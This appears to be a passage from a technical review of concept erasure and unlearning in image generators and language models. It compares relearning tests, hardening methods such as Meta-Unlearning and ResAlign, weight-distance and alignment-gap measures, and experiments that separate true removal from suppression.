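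The fine-tuning also starts with the related concepts, so later checkpoints combine more training with less related images. A revival point therefore can't show whether the amount of training or the choice of images mattered. With ESD-u, golf balls came back after four concepts, and the four closest concepts on the list all involve golf. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the erased model on each concept separately, as George and colleagues also did, avoids this problem.

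### Golf balls and Van Gogh

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) used the same type of curriculum and the same two thresholds, and labeled the checkpoints C0 to C9. The last column gives the corresponding revival points from George and colleagues, where 0 means the concept passed both thresholds before any fine-tuning.

| Erased model | Concept | Found before fine-tuning | Revival, Aladawi and colleagues | Revival, George and colleagues |
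|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | golf ball | about 5% | C1 | 4 |
| ESD-u | Van Gogh | about 5% | C6 | 5 |
| ESD-x | golf ball | about 5% | C4 | not reported |
| ESD-x | Van Gogh | about 5% | none | not reported |
| UCE | golf ball | 80% | erasure had failed | none |
| UCE | Van Gogh | 11% | none | 0 |
| Receler | golf ball | about 5% | none | none |
| Receler | Van Gogh | 0% | none | none |

It is unclear how many images each checkpoint represents. Aladawi and colleagues write that ESD-u's golf balls revived with only 50 images, which would put C1 at 50. But one of their captions matches C0 to C9 with 50 to 500 images, which would put C1 at 100. Van Gogh's C6 therefore represents either 300 or 350 images. George and colleagues' revival points for the same two cases correspond to 200 and 250 images.

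The two studies also report different results for UCE on both concepts. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE failed on golf balls because it is sensitive to settings. If one method can score 1% in one study and 80% in another before the test begins, a revival point describes a particular edited model more than the method.

Aladawi and colleagues attribute the gap between C1 and C6 to how the network stores the two concepts. They argue that a style depends on correlations across many layers, so training has to reactivate many parts at once, while an object is more concentrated and needs fewer changes. This is little more than a guess, because the comparison covers only one style and one object. George and colleagues' results for ESD-u fit it only weakly, with golf balls reviving at 4 and Van Gogh at 5, and their results for SalUn contradict it, with golf balls reviving at 3 and Van Gogh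 at 1. Their ESD revival points also vary widely among concepts that aren't styles, from 2 for dogs and 3 for Lionel Messi to 8 for Pikachu and Brad Pitt and 10 for Angelina Jolie.

Simpler explanations are also possible. Pictures of golf tees may have more in common with golf balls than Fauvist paintings have with Van Gogh's, and one classifier may detect a partial return more readily than the other. Testing the storage explanation would require many styles and objects, with training images matched for similarity to the erased concept.

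### Training a model to resist later training

Erasure also weakens in everyday use, when people fine-tune models on new subjects. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with nudity erased for 200 steps on harmless images. For AdvUnlearn, the most resistant method when other researchers retrained its model on Van Gogh, the share of images flagged rose from 1.8% to 10.4% with one dataset and 29.8% with another, DiffusionDB. The original model's rate was 36.0%. DiffusionDB consists of pictures made with Stable Diffusion, so the higher figure may partly reflect training on images from a generator that can produce nudity. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) and *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) report similar failures.

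Several groups have therefore tried to harden erased models, which means training them in advance to resist later fine-tuning.

**Projected gradient hardening.** Aladawi and colleagues add 100 training steps after the erasure. They first run the model on prompts for similar things that it should keep, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls in the case of golf balls, and record the inputs to each layer. The main directions of these inputs define a projection matrix $P$. With $G$ as the gradient and $\eta$ as the learning rate, each hardening step then changes the layer's weights by

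$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G\,(I - P)$$

For an input $r$ in the main directions, $Pr = r$, so $\Delta W r = 0$ and the layer's output is unchanged.

With ESD-u, hardening delayed the revival of golf balls from C1 to C4. Van Gogh's style no longer revived, though its detection rate peaked at 28.6%, just below the 30% threshold. For golf balls, choosing visually similar things to keep worked better than choosing other sports balls, which delayed revival only to C2.

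Aladawi and colleagues apply the projection only to their own hardening steps. Contrary to their claim, this doesn't guarantee that the erasure survives later fine-tuning, because that fine-tuning uses ordinary gradients and nothing in the weights enforces the projection. The projection also protects the features that golf balls share with pearls and eggs, so removing those features can't explain why the concept returns more slowly. For ESD models, the hardening steps continue ESD's own training, so part of the delay may come from extra erasure. Running the same 100 steps without the projection would settle this, but their comparison of projection strengths doesn't include such a run.

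**Meta-Unlearning.** Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulate an attack during training. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the erased concept, then adjust the starting weights so that this fine-tuning works badly and damages related abilities. For a single simulated step of size $\tau$, their objective is approximately

$$-\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_c) + \tau\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_c)\|_2^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_c)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_r)$$

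where $D_c$ contains pictures of the concept, $D_r$ contains pictures to preserve, and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the last term. Minimising the middle term makes the gradient for relearning small, so relearning starts slowly. Minimising the last term makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that a model that relearns nudity gets worse at drawing skin or women. Gao, Pang and colleagues call this self-destruction.

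The table shows the share of test images with nudity after 300 steps of later fine-tuning, first without and then with Meta-Unlearning. FLUX generated the training images.

| Erasure method | Trained on explicit images | Trained on harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 34.5% → 26.1% | 14.8% → 4.2% |
| SDD | 54.2% → 48.6% | 18.3% → 7.8% |
| UCE | 36.6% → 25.4% | 26.8% → 4.2% |
| RECE | 22.5% → 13.4% | 7.8% → 5.6% |

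The hardened models still relearn nudity from explicit images, though usually more slowly. They resist relearning from harmless images much better, but the hardened UCE model also started at 1.4%, compared with 16.9% without hardening. On Aladawi and colleagues' curriculum, Meta-Unlearning completely prevented golf balls from returning but delayed Van Gogh's return only from C6 to C7. Their own method showed the reverse pattern. Meta-Unlearning took about two hours, compared with six minutes for projected gradient hardening.

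**ResAlign.** Li, Gu and colleagues' method adds a penalty for harm that returns after simulated fine-tuning. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \beta\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model denoises explicit images badly, $\mathcal{R}$ preserves other abilities and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights after fine-tuning. The simulations vary the data, learning rate, optimiser and number of steps. To avoid tracing each run step by step, Li, Gu and colleagues treat its end point as the solution of

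$$\theta_{\text{FT}} \approx \arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\theta' - \theta\|_2^2$$

The parameter $\gamma$ controls how far the weights may move from their starting point. Limiting this movement makes it possible to work out from the final weights alone how a change in the starting weights would affect the result.

They also suggest why the penalty works. Suppose fine-tuning moves each weight by a small random amount with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The expected increase in the harm loss is then about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\text{Tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The penalty therefore favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. Real fine-tuning follows a gradient instead of a random direction, so this is only a rough account.

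After fine-tuning on the two harmless datasets, the share of flagged images from ResAlign's model rose from 0.1% to 1.9% on one and 6.9% on the other, far below the rates for the other methods. Li, Gu and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fully resist harmful training data, because an attacker can always teach the concept as something new.

### A blocked path is not an empty model

Hardening can increase the number of steps needed to relearn a concept without removing any of it from the network. Suppose that part of a network draws churches perfectly, and that two weights, $a$ and $b$, control how strongly its output reaches the picture. If the loss is $(1-ab)^2$, each step of gradient descent adds the learning rate times $2b(1-ab)$ to $a$, and the learning rate times $2a(1-ab)$ to $b$. If an edit sets both weights to 0.5, their product is 0.25, and with a learning rate of 0.01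 it climbs to 0.5 in about 27 steps. If hardening lowers both weights to 0.01, the gradients start close to zero and the product takes about 230 steps to reach 0.5. If both weights are exactly zero, the gradients are also zero and the product never changes.

The part that draws churches is the same in all three cases, and setting $a$ and $b$ to 1 would restore it at once. Relearning cost measures how hard the concept is to recover with a particular kind of training, and Meta-Unlearning's penalty on gradient size directly affects that difficulty.

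The choice of optimiser matters for the same reason. Adam largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, so in this example it would need only about 70 steps from 0.01. In Li, Gu and colleagues' tests on DiffusionDB, 1.2% of the ResAlign model's images were flagged after low-rank fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, compared with 6.9% after fine-tuning with Adam. This fits a blocked path, although Adam also tends to move the weights further at a given learning rate. A hardened model therefore needs testing with several optimisers and learning rates, and should be judged by the lowest relearning cost found.

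Gao, Pang and colleagues' own pictures suggest that some of the lost ability is easy to recover. They fine-tuned a hardened UCE model on explicit images and prompted it with "woman" after each of the first 12 steps. The picture after one step had no human features, but the model drew women better over the following steps, though still at low quality. Twelve steps are very few for learning to draw people from scratch.

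Unusually slow relearning can come from general damage to the model as well as from active resistance. The ResAlign model learned to draw a particular new dog almost as well as the original Stable Diffusion did, so general damage is unlikely to explain why nudity did not return.

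## Measuring how far the weights moved

A relearning test requires training, and its result depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the images. The distance between the original and edited weights does not depend on these choices, and anyone with both files can compute it in minutes without generating an image. Researchers hope this distance predicts relearning cost, because a small change to the weights may be easy for later training to reverse.

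The distance the weights moved gives some indication of how many steps it would take to reverse an edit exactly. After an edit of 1,000 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, no weight lies much more than 0.01 from its original value, so another 1,000 steps at the same rate could in principle return them all. Exactly reversing an edit that moved some weights ten times as far would take about ten times as many steps. But the generator can relearn a concept long before its weights return to their original values, and with weights quite different from the original ones.

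### Three descriptions of an edit

Let $W_\ell$ be the weights of layer $\ell$ before the edit, $W'_\ell$ the weights after it, and $\Delta W_\ell = W'_\ell - W_\ell$ the change. The global Euclidean distance treats all the weights as one long vector:

$$d = \|\theta' - \theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_\ell \|\Delta W_\ell\|_F^2}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The distance grows with the number of weights, even if each one moves by the same amount, so distances are hard to compare between models of different sizes. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 moves a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, by roughly 66. The same noise would move Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser, which has about 860 million weights, by almost 590.

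The relative change puts each layer on its own scale:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F}{\|W_\ell\|_F}$$

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, use this ratio to find the layers that an edit has changed in image and video generators. They count a layer as edited if its ratio is above $10^{-8}$, and the smallest real change they found was about $10^{-4}$.

Neither number describes the shape of the change. For that, one can split $\Delta W_\ell$ into separate directions with a singular value decomposition:

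$$\Delta W_\ell = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sum_i \sigma_i^2 = \|\Delta W_\ell\|_F^2$$

When the input is the unit vector $v_i$, the edit adds $\sigma_i u_i$ to the layer's output. The singular values $\sigma_i$ form the spectrum of the change, and the number of nonzero values is its rank. Because of rounding errors, very few values are exactly zero, so estimating the rank requires a cutoff. Deng and colleagues use the squares $\sigma_i^2$, which are the eigenvalues of $\Delta W_\ell^\top \Delta W_\ell$, and ignore any below a thousandth of the largest.

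For UCE, the rank follows from the formula. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

$$\Delta W = \left(V - W^{\text{old}}A\right)A^\top\left(AA^\top + BB^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix $A$ has one column for each edited text vector, so the rank of the change can't exceed the number of vectors. If UCE edits a single vector for "church", each key or value matrix changes by a rank-1 matrix. Fine-tuning the same matrices, as ESD-x does, has no such limit. The difference matters even if two edits have the same norm. A change of norm 1 in a single direction shifts the output for that direction by 1, while the same norm spread evenly over 100 directions shifts the output for each by only 0.1.

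### Distance from the original and distance from a retrained model

A large distance from the original model shows that the edit changed a lot. It does not show that the edited model has come any closer to one that never saw the data. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, study the distance to such a model, which they call the verification error:

$$v = \|\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{retrained}}\|_2$$

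This is much closer to the definition of removal. As $v$ approaches zero, the two networks' outputs on any fixed set of inputs converge.

Thudi and colleagues point out a problem with the measure, which is that anyone who has the retrained model could use it instead of the edited one. The measure is also noisy, because tiny rounding differences can lead two training runs to different weights even when they start from the same weights and use the data in the same order. An experimenter would therefore need several retrained models to find out how far apart their weights are. A positive error also doesn't prove that the data still has any influence. Reordering the neurons in a layer and adjusting the next layer to match moves the weights far from where they were, but the network still computes exactly the same function.

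In practice, verification error can also fail to track measures based on a network's outputs. Thudi and colleagues compared it with a privacy risk score, which uses the outputs to estimate how likely it is that a network was trained on a given picture. Over 27 sets of original, unlearned and retrained networks, a lower privacy risk did not go with a lower verification error (the correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100).

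To avoid retraining, they derive a substitute, the unlearning error:

$$e = \eta^2\,\frac{\|w_t - w_0\|_2}{t}\;\sigma_{\text{avg}}\;\frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_t$ are the weights before and after the original training, $t$ is the number of training steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of the loss's largest curvature. The formula estimates how much influence the paper's quick unlearning step would miss. It uses only the history of the original training, so it would give ESD and UCE the same score.

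### A longer move can lose less

A very small example shows the main flaw of distance as a measure of depth. Let a layer be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which passes on its two inputs unchanged, and let the first input carry the concept. One edit sets the concept's direction to zero, and another flips its sign:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{zero}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{flip}} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

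Zeroing moves the weights by 1 and destroys the signal, since every value of the first input now gives 0. Flipping the sign moves them by 2 but loses no information, since an input of 3 becomes −3, which a newly trained probe could read just as well. The next layer could also undo the flip by reversing the signs of one set of its weights. Yet measured by distance, the flip counts as the deeper edit. Relative change puts the two edits in the same order, and the matrix rank of the weight change is 1 for both.

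Weight distance can also be large when the model's function hasn't changed. Cross-attention compares queries with keys through the product $(W_q x)\cdot(W_k c)$. If someone multiplies $W_k$ by 10 and divides $W_q$ by 10, every product stays the same and so does every image, apart from rounding. A developer could make the distance as large as they like by choosing a larger factor.

The location of an edit matters too. ESD-x and UCE change only cross-attention, while ESD-u changes the other denoiser layers, so a single global distance doesn't show which part of the network changed. A small change to a matrix that every church prompt depends on may affect the images more than a large change elsewhere. In an experiment by Aladawi and colleagues, Van Gogh's style returned after ESD-u but not after ESD-x, which they explain by the location of the edits. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning updates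 the weights ESD-u edits and can directly reverse the change, while repairing the link between word and image that ESD-x breaks takes more specific training. This explanation is incomplete, because fine-tuning a whole denoiser normally updates cross-attention as well.

### Image classifiers that moved further and relearned less

Despite these flaws, distance could be a useful guide if real edits rarely resemble the flip. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They made classifiers forget individual training pictures instead of whole classes, which let them train an exact reference network without those pictures.

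In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had to forget 500 of its 5,000 airplane pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues chose unusual airplanes, because a network recognises typical ones even if it never trained on them. The reference network labelled slightly under half of the unusual ones correctly. The researchers then fine-tuned each unlearned network for ten epochs on the remaining training pictures, and in some runs they added 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones. They tested each network on forgotten pictures left out of the fine-tuning.

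SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers (which pushes the activations for forgotten pictures away from their original values) failed badly. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy on the forgotten pictures from around 50% to nearly 100%, even when it included none of those pictures, while the reference network's accuracy hardly changed. The unlearned networks must therefore have retained information about those particular pictures.

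These methods had also moved the weights only a short distance. Two methods that shrink weights during fine-tuning, L1 Sparse and "catastrophic forgetting" (continued training with weight decay), moved them further and resisted relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed two methods to increase the distance. Weight Distortion adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by training on the remaining pictures. Weight Dist Reg maximises the distance from the original weights while keeping the loss on those pictures low. These two methods moved the weights furthest and resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods.

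With Weight Distortion, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 43.5% after one epoch of repair, and later fine-tuning raised it only to 61.1%. Catastrophic forgetting had forgotten nothing after one epoch and needed 100 to do about as well, going from 41.8% to 66.1% in the relearning test. But the noise in Weight Distortion lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures, which was 90.1% after relearning, compared with 92.8% for catastrophic forgetting with 100 epochs. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a general conflict between resistance to relearning and accuracy.

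They also examined linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks on a straight line between two sets of weights. For a mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

The two networks are linearly connected if the loss doesn't rise noticeably along the way. The height of the barrier between them is

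$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{original}}) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{unlearned}})\right]$$

Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy along this line and found a clear barrier between the original and the reference network. They also found barriers for methods with some resistance to relearning, but none for SCRUB. This pattern held only partly for a method that deliberately creates a barrier. Its barrier was higher than those of the other methods, but its weights stayed fairly close to the original, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less than the two methods that increase distance. They conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than the barrier does.

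A barrier can also appear when an edit has removed nothing. Suppose an edit flips the concept's sign in one layer and flips it back in the next. The original and edited networks then behave identically. On the line between their weights, the signal's strength is $(1-2\alpha)^2$, which falls from 1 to 0 at the halfway point and then returns to 1.

The pattern mostly held on Imagenette, whose pictures have a higher resolution. The table shows accuracies before and after fine-tuning without any forgotten pictures.

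| Network | Forgotten pictures, before | Forgotten pictures, after | Other test pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without them | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

Of the three unlearning methods, Weight Dist Reg ends closest to the retrained network, but it had barely forgotten the pictures before the fine-tuning started. It became vulnerable to relearning on a larger ResNet-34, which Siddiqui and colleagues attribute to reusing the settings from ResNet-18. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

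A method that rewards distance could also slow relearning just by inflating the weights. ResNets normalise the output of their layers, so multiplying a layer's weights by ten hardly affects what the network computes, but a training step of fixed size then changes the layer only a tenth as much relative to its weights. Siddiqui and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for relearning, and trying higher rates would test whether inflated weights explain some of the resistance.

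### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that it matters more which weights an edit changes than how far it moves them. They suggest that an edit should last if it changes weights that matter for the forgotten material and leaves alone those that matter for everything else. Their evidence comes from language models.

Their alignment gap measures this without any relearning. They run the original model on 128 text sequences about the forgotten material and 128 about the rest, and record how strongly each input channel $j$ of a layer responds. Let $x_j^f$ be the average strength on forgotten texts and $x_j^r$ the average on retained ones. Each weight gets two importance scores:

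$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $D_{ij} = (\Delta W_{ij})^2$ as the squared change, the forget-retain alignment gap is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

where both cosines run over all the layers included. The gap is high if the largest changes are in weights with a high $F$ and a low $R$.

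This might predict relearning because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ in a linear layer is proportional to the input $x_j$. If a channel is active on forgotten texts but inactive on retained ones, training on retained texts can't change its weights, so an edit to them survives. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues note that the argument is weaker when the training includes forgotten texts, because these activate the channel again, so they ran their main comparison with both kinds of text.

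The experiments used TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model first learns facts about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. The reference model starts from the same pretrained network but trains only on the authors to be retained. Knowledge was measured by extraction strength. If a model needs the first three words of a ten-word answer before it can complete the rest, its extraction strength is 0.7. The relearning test was one epoch of fine-tuning on the forgotten and retained authors together.

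GradDiff and NPO train the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. RMU scrambles the activations for forgotten texts. Selective Pruning sets whole neurons to zero, and FRP, the group's own method, zeroes individual weights with a high $F$ and a low $R$. The table shows results for a one-billion-weight model made to forget 10% of the authors.

| Model | Distance from original | Alignment gap × 100 | Extraction strength before relearning | Gain from relearning |
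|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.3 | n/a | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| GradDiff | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.430 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.300 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.002 | 0.056 | 0.644 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.1 | 0.269 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| FRP | 111.3 | 2.083 | 0.062 | 0.059 |

The reference model is the most informative comparison because it never learned about the authors. It regains almost nothing and lies only 3.3 from the original, while FRP moved the weights more than 30 times as far. A model can therefore lack a concept without being far from the original, and an edit can move the weights much further than the reference without matching it. The reference lies so close partly because it and the original started from the same pretrained network. A generator retrained from scratch would probably end up much further away.

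Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared the two predictors on 30 unlearned models, which covered five methods, three amounts of forgetting and two model sizes. They excluded models that the unlearning had ruined. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always goes with less regained knowledge.

| Model size | Distance | Alignment gap | Distance, without FRP | Alignment gap, without FRP |
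|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.74 |

Leaving out FRP matters because FRP selects weights by the same two importance scores that the gap uses. Without it, distance has almost no predictive value in these figures, while the gap still predicts well.

However, recalculating the correlations without FRP from the scores that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues list for individual models gives about −0.30 for the alignment gap, not the −0.74 in their comparison. The correlation for distance is −0.10, the same as they report. Many of the listed scores are tied after rounding, but even the most favourable ordering of the ties gives only −0.38 for the gap. The gap may still be the better predictor, but its advantage is less certain than it appears in the table.

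Weight distance mainly distinguishes pruning from ordinary training. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only a coarse ranking of methods that change nearly all the weights. RMU and NPO have nearly identical gaps in the table of methods, but RMU regained more than twice as much as NPO.

Two of their controls are more convincing than the correlations. In a model with 14 billion weights, they added random noise that moved the weights by 404, close to FRP's 443. Accuracy on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 58.3% to only 56.2% with the noise, but to 42.9% with FRP. The model forgot almost nothing with the noise, so distance alone can't distinguish the two. The gap (times 100) was 0.39 for the noise and 9.20 for FRP. In the other control, they compared Selective Pruning and FRP at almost the same distance, 120.1 and 122.8. In the relearning test, extraction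 strength rose by 0.144 for Selective Pruning and by 0.049 for FRP. At these settings, FRP also damaged the model's other abilities more, which could account for part of the difference.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports similar damage in some unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They appeared to resist relearning, but they regained little in the test because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

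When relearning continues, even FRP ends up with a much higher extraction strength than the reference model. In a longer test, extraction strength after ten epochs was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP, but only 0.365 for the reference model. FRP and the reference had started at almost the same level, so the FRP model probably retained information that gave it a considerable advantage in relearning.

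The alignment gap also can't distinguish the two edits to the identity matrix. Suppose the concept's channel is four times as active on forgotten material as on the rest, and the other channel is four times as active on the rest. Both edits then have a gap of about 0.94, because squaring the change discards its sign and the cosine discards its size. The measure shows whether an edit changed the right weights, but not whether it destroyed or rearranged the information in them.

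Linear mode connectivity was of little use on these language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found no barrier for 42 models made with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP, although the models' resistance to relearning varied greatly. Only Selective Pruning produced barriers.

### The missing test on image generators

There seems to be no published test of whether weight distance predicts relearning cost in an image generator. The evidence from classifiers concerns individual pictures of a class the network can still recognize, and that from language models concerns facts about invented people, so both cases are quite different from erasing churches from Stable Diffusion.

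The closest result comes from *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which follows the straight line between the weights of an original generator and those of an unlearned one. Along most of the line, a classifier recognised the concept in nearly 100% of the model's images. The rate then dropped abruptly to 0%, at a point that differed between concepts. A model's weights can therefore move much of the way to the erased ones without any visible loss in its ability to draw the concept.

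This also limits what the full distance $d$ can show about how far the erased model is from producing the concept again. If the concept disappears at a mixing weight of $\alpha^*$, some weights that still produce it lie within about $(1-\alpha^*)\,d$ of the erased model. With $\alpha^* = 0.8$, for example, moving a fifth of the way back to the original weights would restore the concept, however large $d$ is. Fine-tuning may find a shorter route in another direction, or it may not find this one.

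An experimenter could test this directly without much difficulty by erasing the same object with several methods and at several strengths, then comparing each model's distance with its relearning cost. As a control, they could add random noise of the same size to the original model. The alignment gap is not specific to language, so they could also compute it for a denoiser's layers from prompts with and without the object.

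Deng and colleagues show that weight differences can also reveal which concept was targeted, so an edit may expose what its developer wanted to hide.

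## How well each measure separates removal from suppression

To interpret scores from probes, activation injection, relearning cost and weight distance, an experimenter has to apply each measure to models whose true state is known. The simplest test compares a model that never trained on the concept with one that did and in which the experimenter then deliberately masked the concept. Both models give equally clean samples. A good measure scores the never-trained model as removed and the masked model as suppressed. Scoring the never-trained model as suppressed is a false alarm, and scoring the masked model as removed is a miss.

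One pair of models is too few because most scores vary between training runs. A useless measure would still rank every masked model above every never-trained one by chance in 1 case out of 6 with two models of each kind, and in 1 case out of 252 with five of each.

### Language models with matching outputs

Researchers have come closest to this test with language models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and another model of the same design on the English text only. They call the English-only model the oracle. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the divergence between the two approached zero. They gave a new model with random weights the same training.

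The three models now behave almost identically, and all are bad at Korean, but only one has weights that come from a model that knew the language. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and, for each number of steps, used the rate that restored the most Korean. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the model that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

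Relearning cost therefore passes the test here, while any audit that only samples outputs would fail it. The control model with random starting weights shows that imitating the oracle doesn't in itself speed up relearning. However, the bilingual model had seen twice as much text, so it might learn any new language faster. A second experiment, on arithmetic, avoids this problem by training both models for 1,000 steps, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division in the oracle's training data. The result was the same.

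Lee and colleagues also made models that lie between the two extremes. They masked an ability with an ordinary unlearning method, damaged the masked model's weights, and repaired the damage by training on the masked model's outputs. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{masked}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ scales it and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. With $P$ as performance on the forgotten task after relearning, they scored each repaired model by

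$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{masked}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{masked}}}$$

The masked model scores 0 on this scale and a model trained on filtered data scores 1. For Korean, the score rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. The strongest setting matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. Researchers could use a series of models like this to check whether a probe result or a weight distance also changes steadily with the depth of erasure.

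### Filtered training data and a deliberate mask

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they filtered out texts related to biological threats before training. They trained others on all the texts and then applied Circuit Breaking, which trains small adapters to push the activations for harmful texts away from their original values. The weights under those adapters still hold the knowledge, so these models are deliberately masked. On ordinary questions, the filtered and masked models did about equally badly.

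The main fine-tuning test ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The table compares the two kinds of model on this and other tests.

| Test | Filtered model | Masked model | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | resists for 10,000 steps | relearns faster | yes |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | no change | knowledge returns quickly | yes |
| Altered activations, answers scored separately | resists better | resists less well | yes |
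| Altered activations, multiple choice | score rises | resists better with extra adversarial training | no, reversed |
| Answer supplied in a passage | answers well | often fails | no, reversed |

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text separates the models most clearly. It adds no knowledge of biological threats, so the filtered model has nothing to recover. This supports testing an erased generator with unrelated images.

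The results for altered activations depend on how O'Brien and colleagues score the answers. They optimised changes to the activations on 32 questions and tested the models on others. With multiple-choice questions, the filtered model's score rose as if it already knew the answers. The same attack failed when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. An image detector that accepts cat fur as a cat could similarly make a removed concept look as if it had only been suppressed.

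Supplying the passage reverses the order because the filtered model can process text as well as any other model, while Circuit Breaking disrupts the processing of the passage. Injected vectors and half-finished images also supply part of the answer, so a generator never trained on the concept might do better on them than one in which the concept is masked.

In another experiment, training on deliberately false biology texts often raised the filtered models' scores, even though the texts couldn't have taught them the right answers. An equivalent control for images would be to fine-tune on pictures of castles captioned "church". If the detector then reports churches, it is probably responding to stone towers.

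The filtered models are an imperfect reference. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was 8.4% of the main training documents. It probably also removed some ordinary biology, and lacking that background could make relearning somewhat slower than it would be for a perfectly matched reference.

### Image models with a retrained reference

Probes can't separate removal from suppression unless the experimenter corrects for a baseline. Gao and colleagues could read a CIFAR-10 class with 77% accuracy from a network retrained without it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) reports a similar false alarm in a test that uses no pictures of the class.

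One method generates random vectors in the space of a classifier's last activations and labels them with the classifier's final layer. Vectors labeled with high confidence keep their labels, while those labeled with the least confidence are relabeled as the forgotten class. The method then retrains only the final layer on these vectors and tests the network on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network that had never been trained on the missing class went from 0% to 33% accuracy on that class.

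After the same procedure, accuracy on the forgotten class was 33% for SCRUB, 72% for Random-label and 81% for SalUn. These results agree well with Gao and colleagues' corrected probe results, in which SCRUB was near the retrained baseline and the other two were far above it. The two sets of results disagree on CIFAR-100, where SCRUB reached 75% and the retrained network 47%, but Gao and colleagues' probe had placed SCRUB below the baseline. Each group trained its own networks, so the disagreement could come from the models or the measures.

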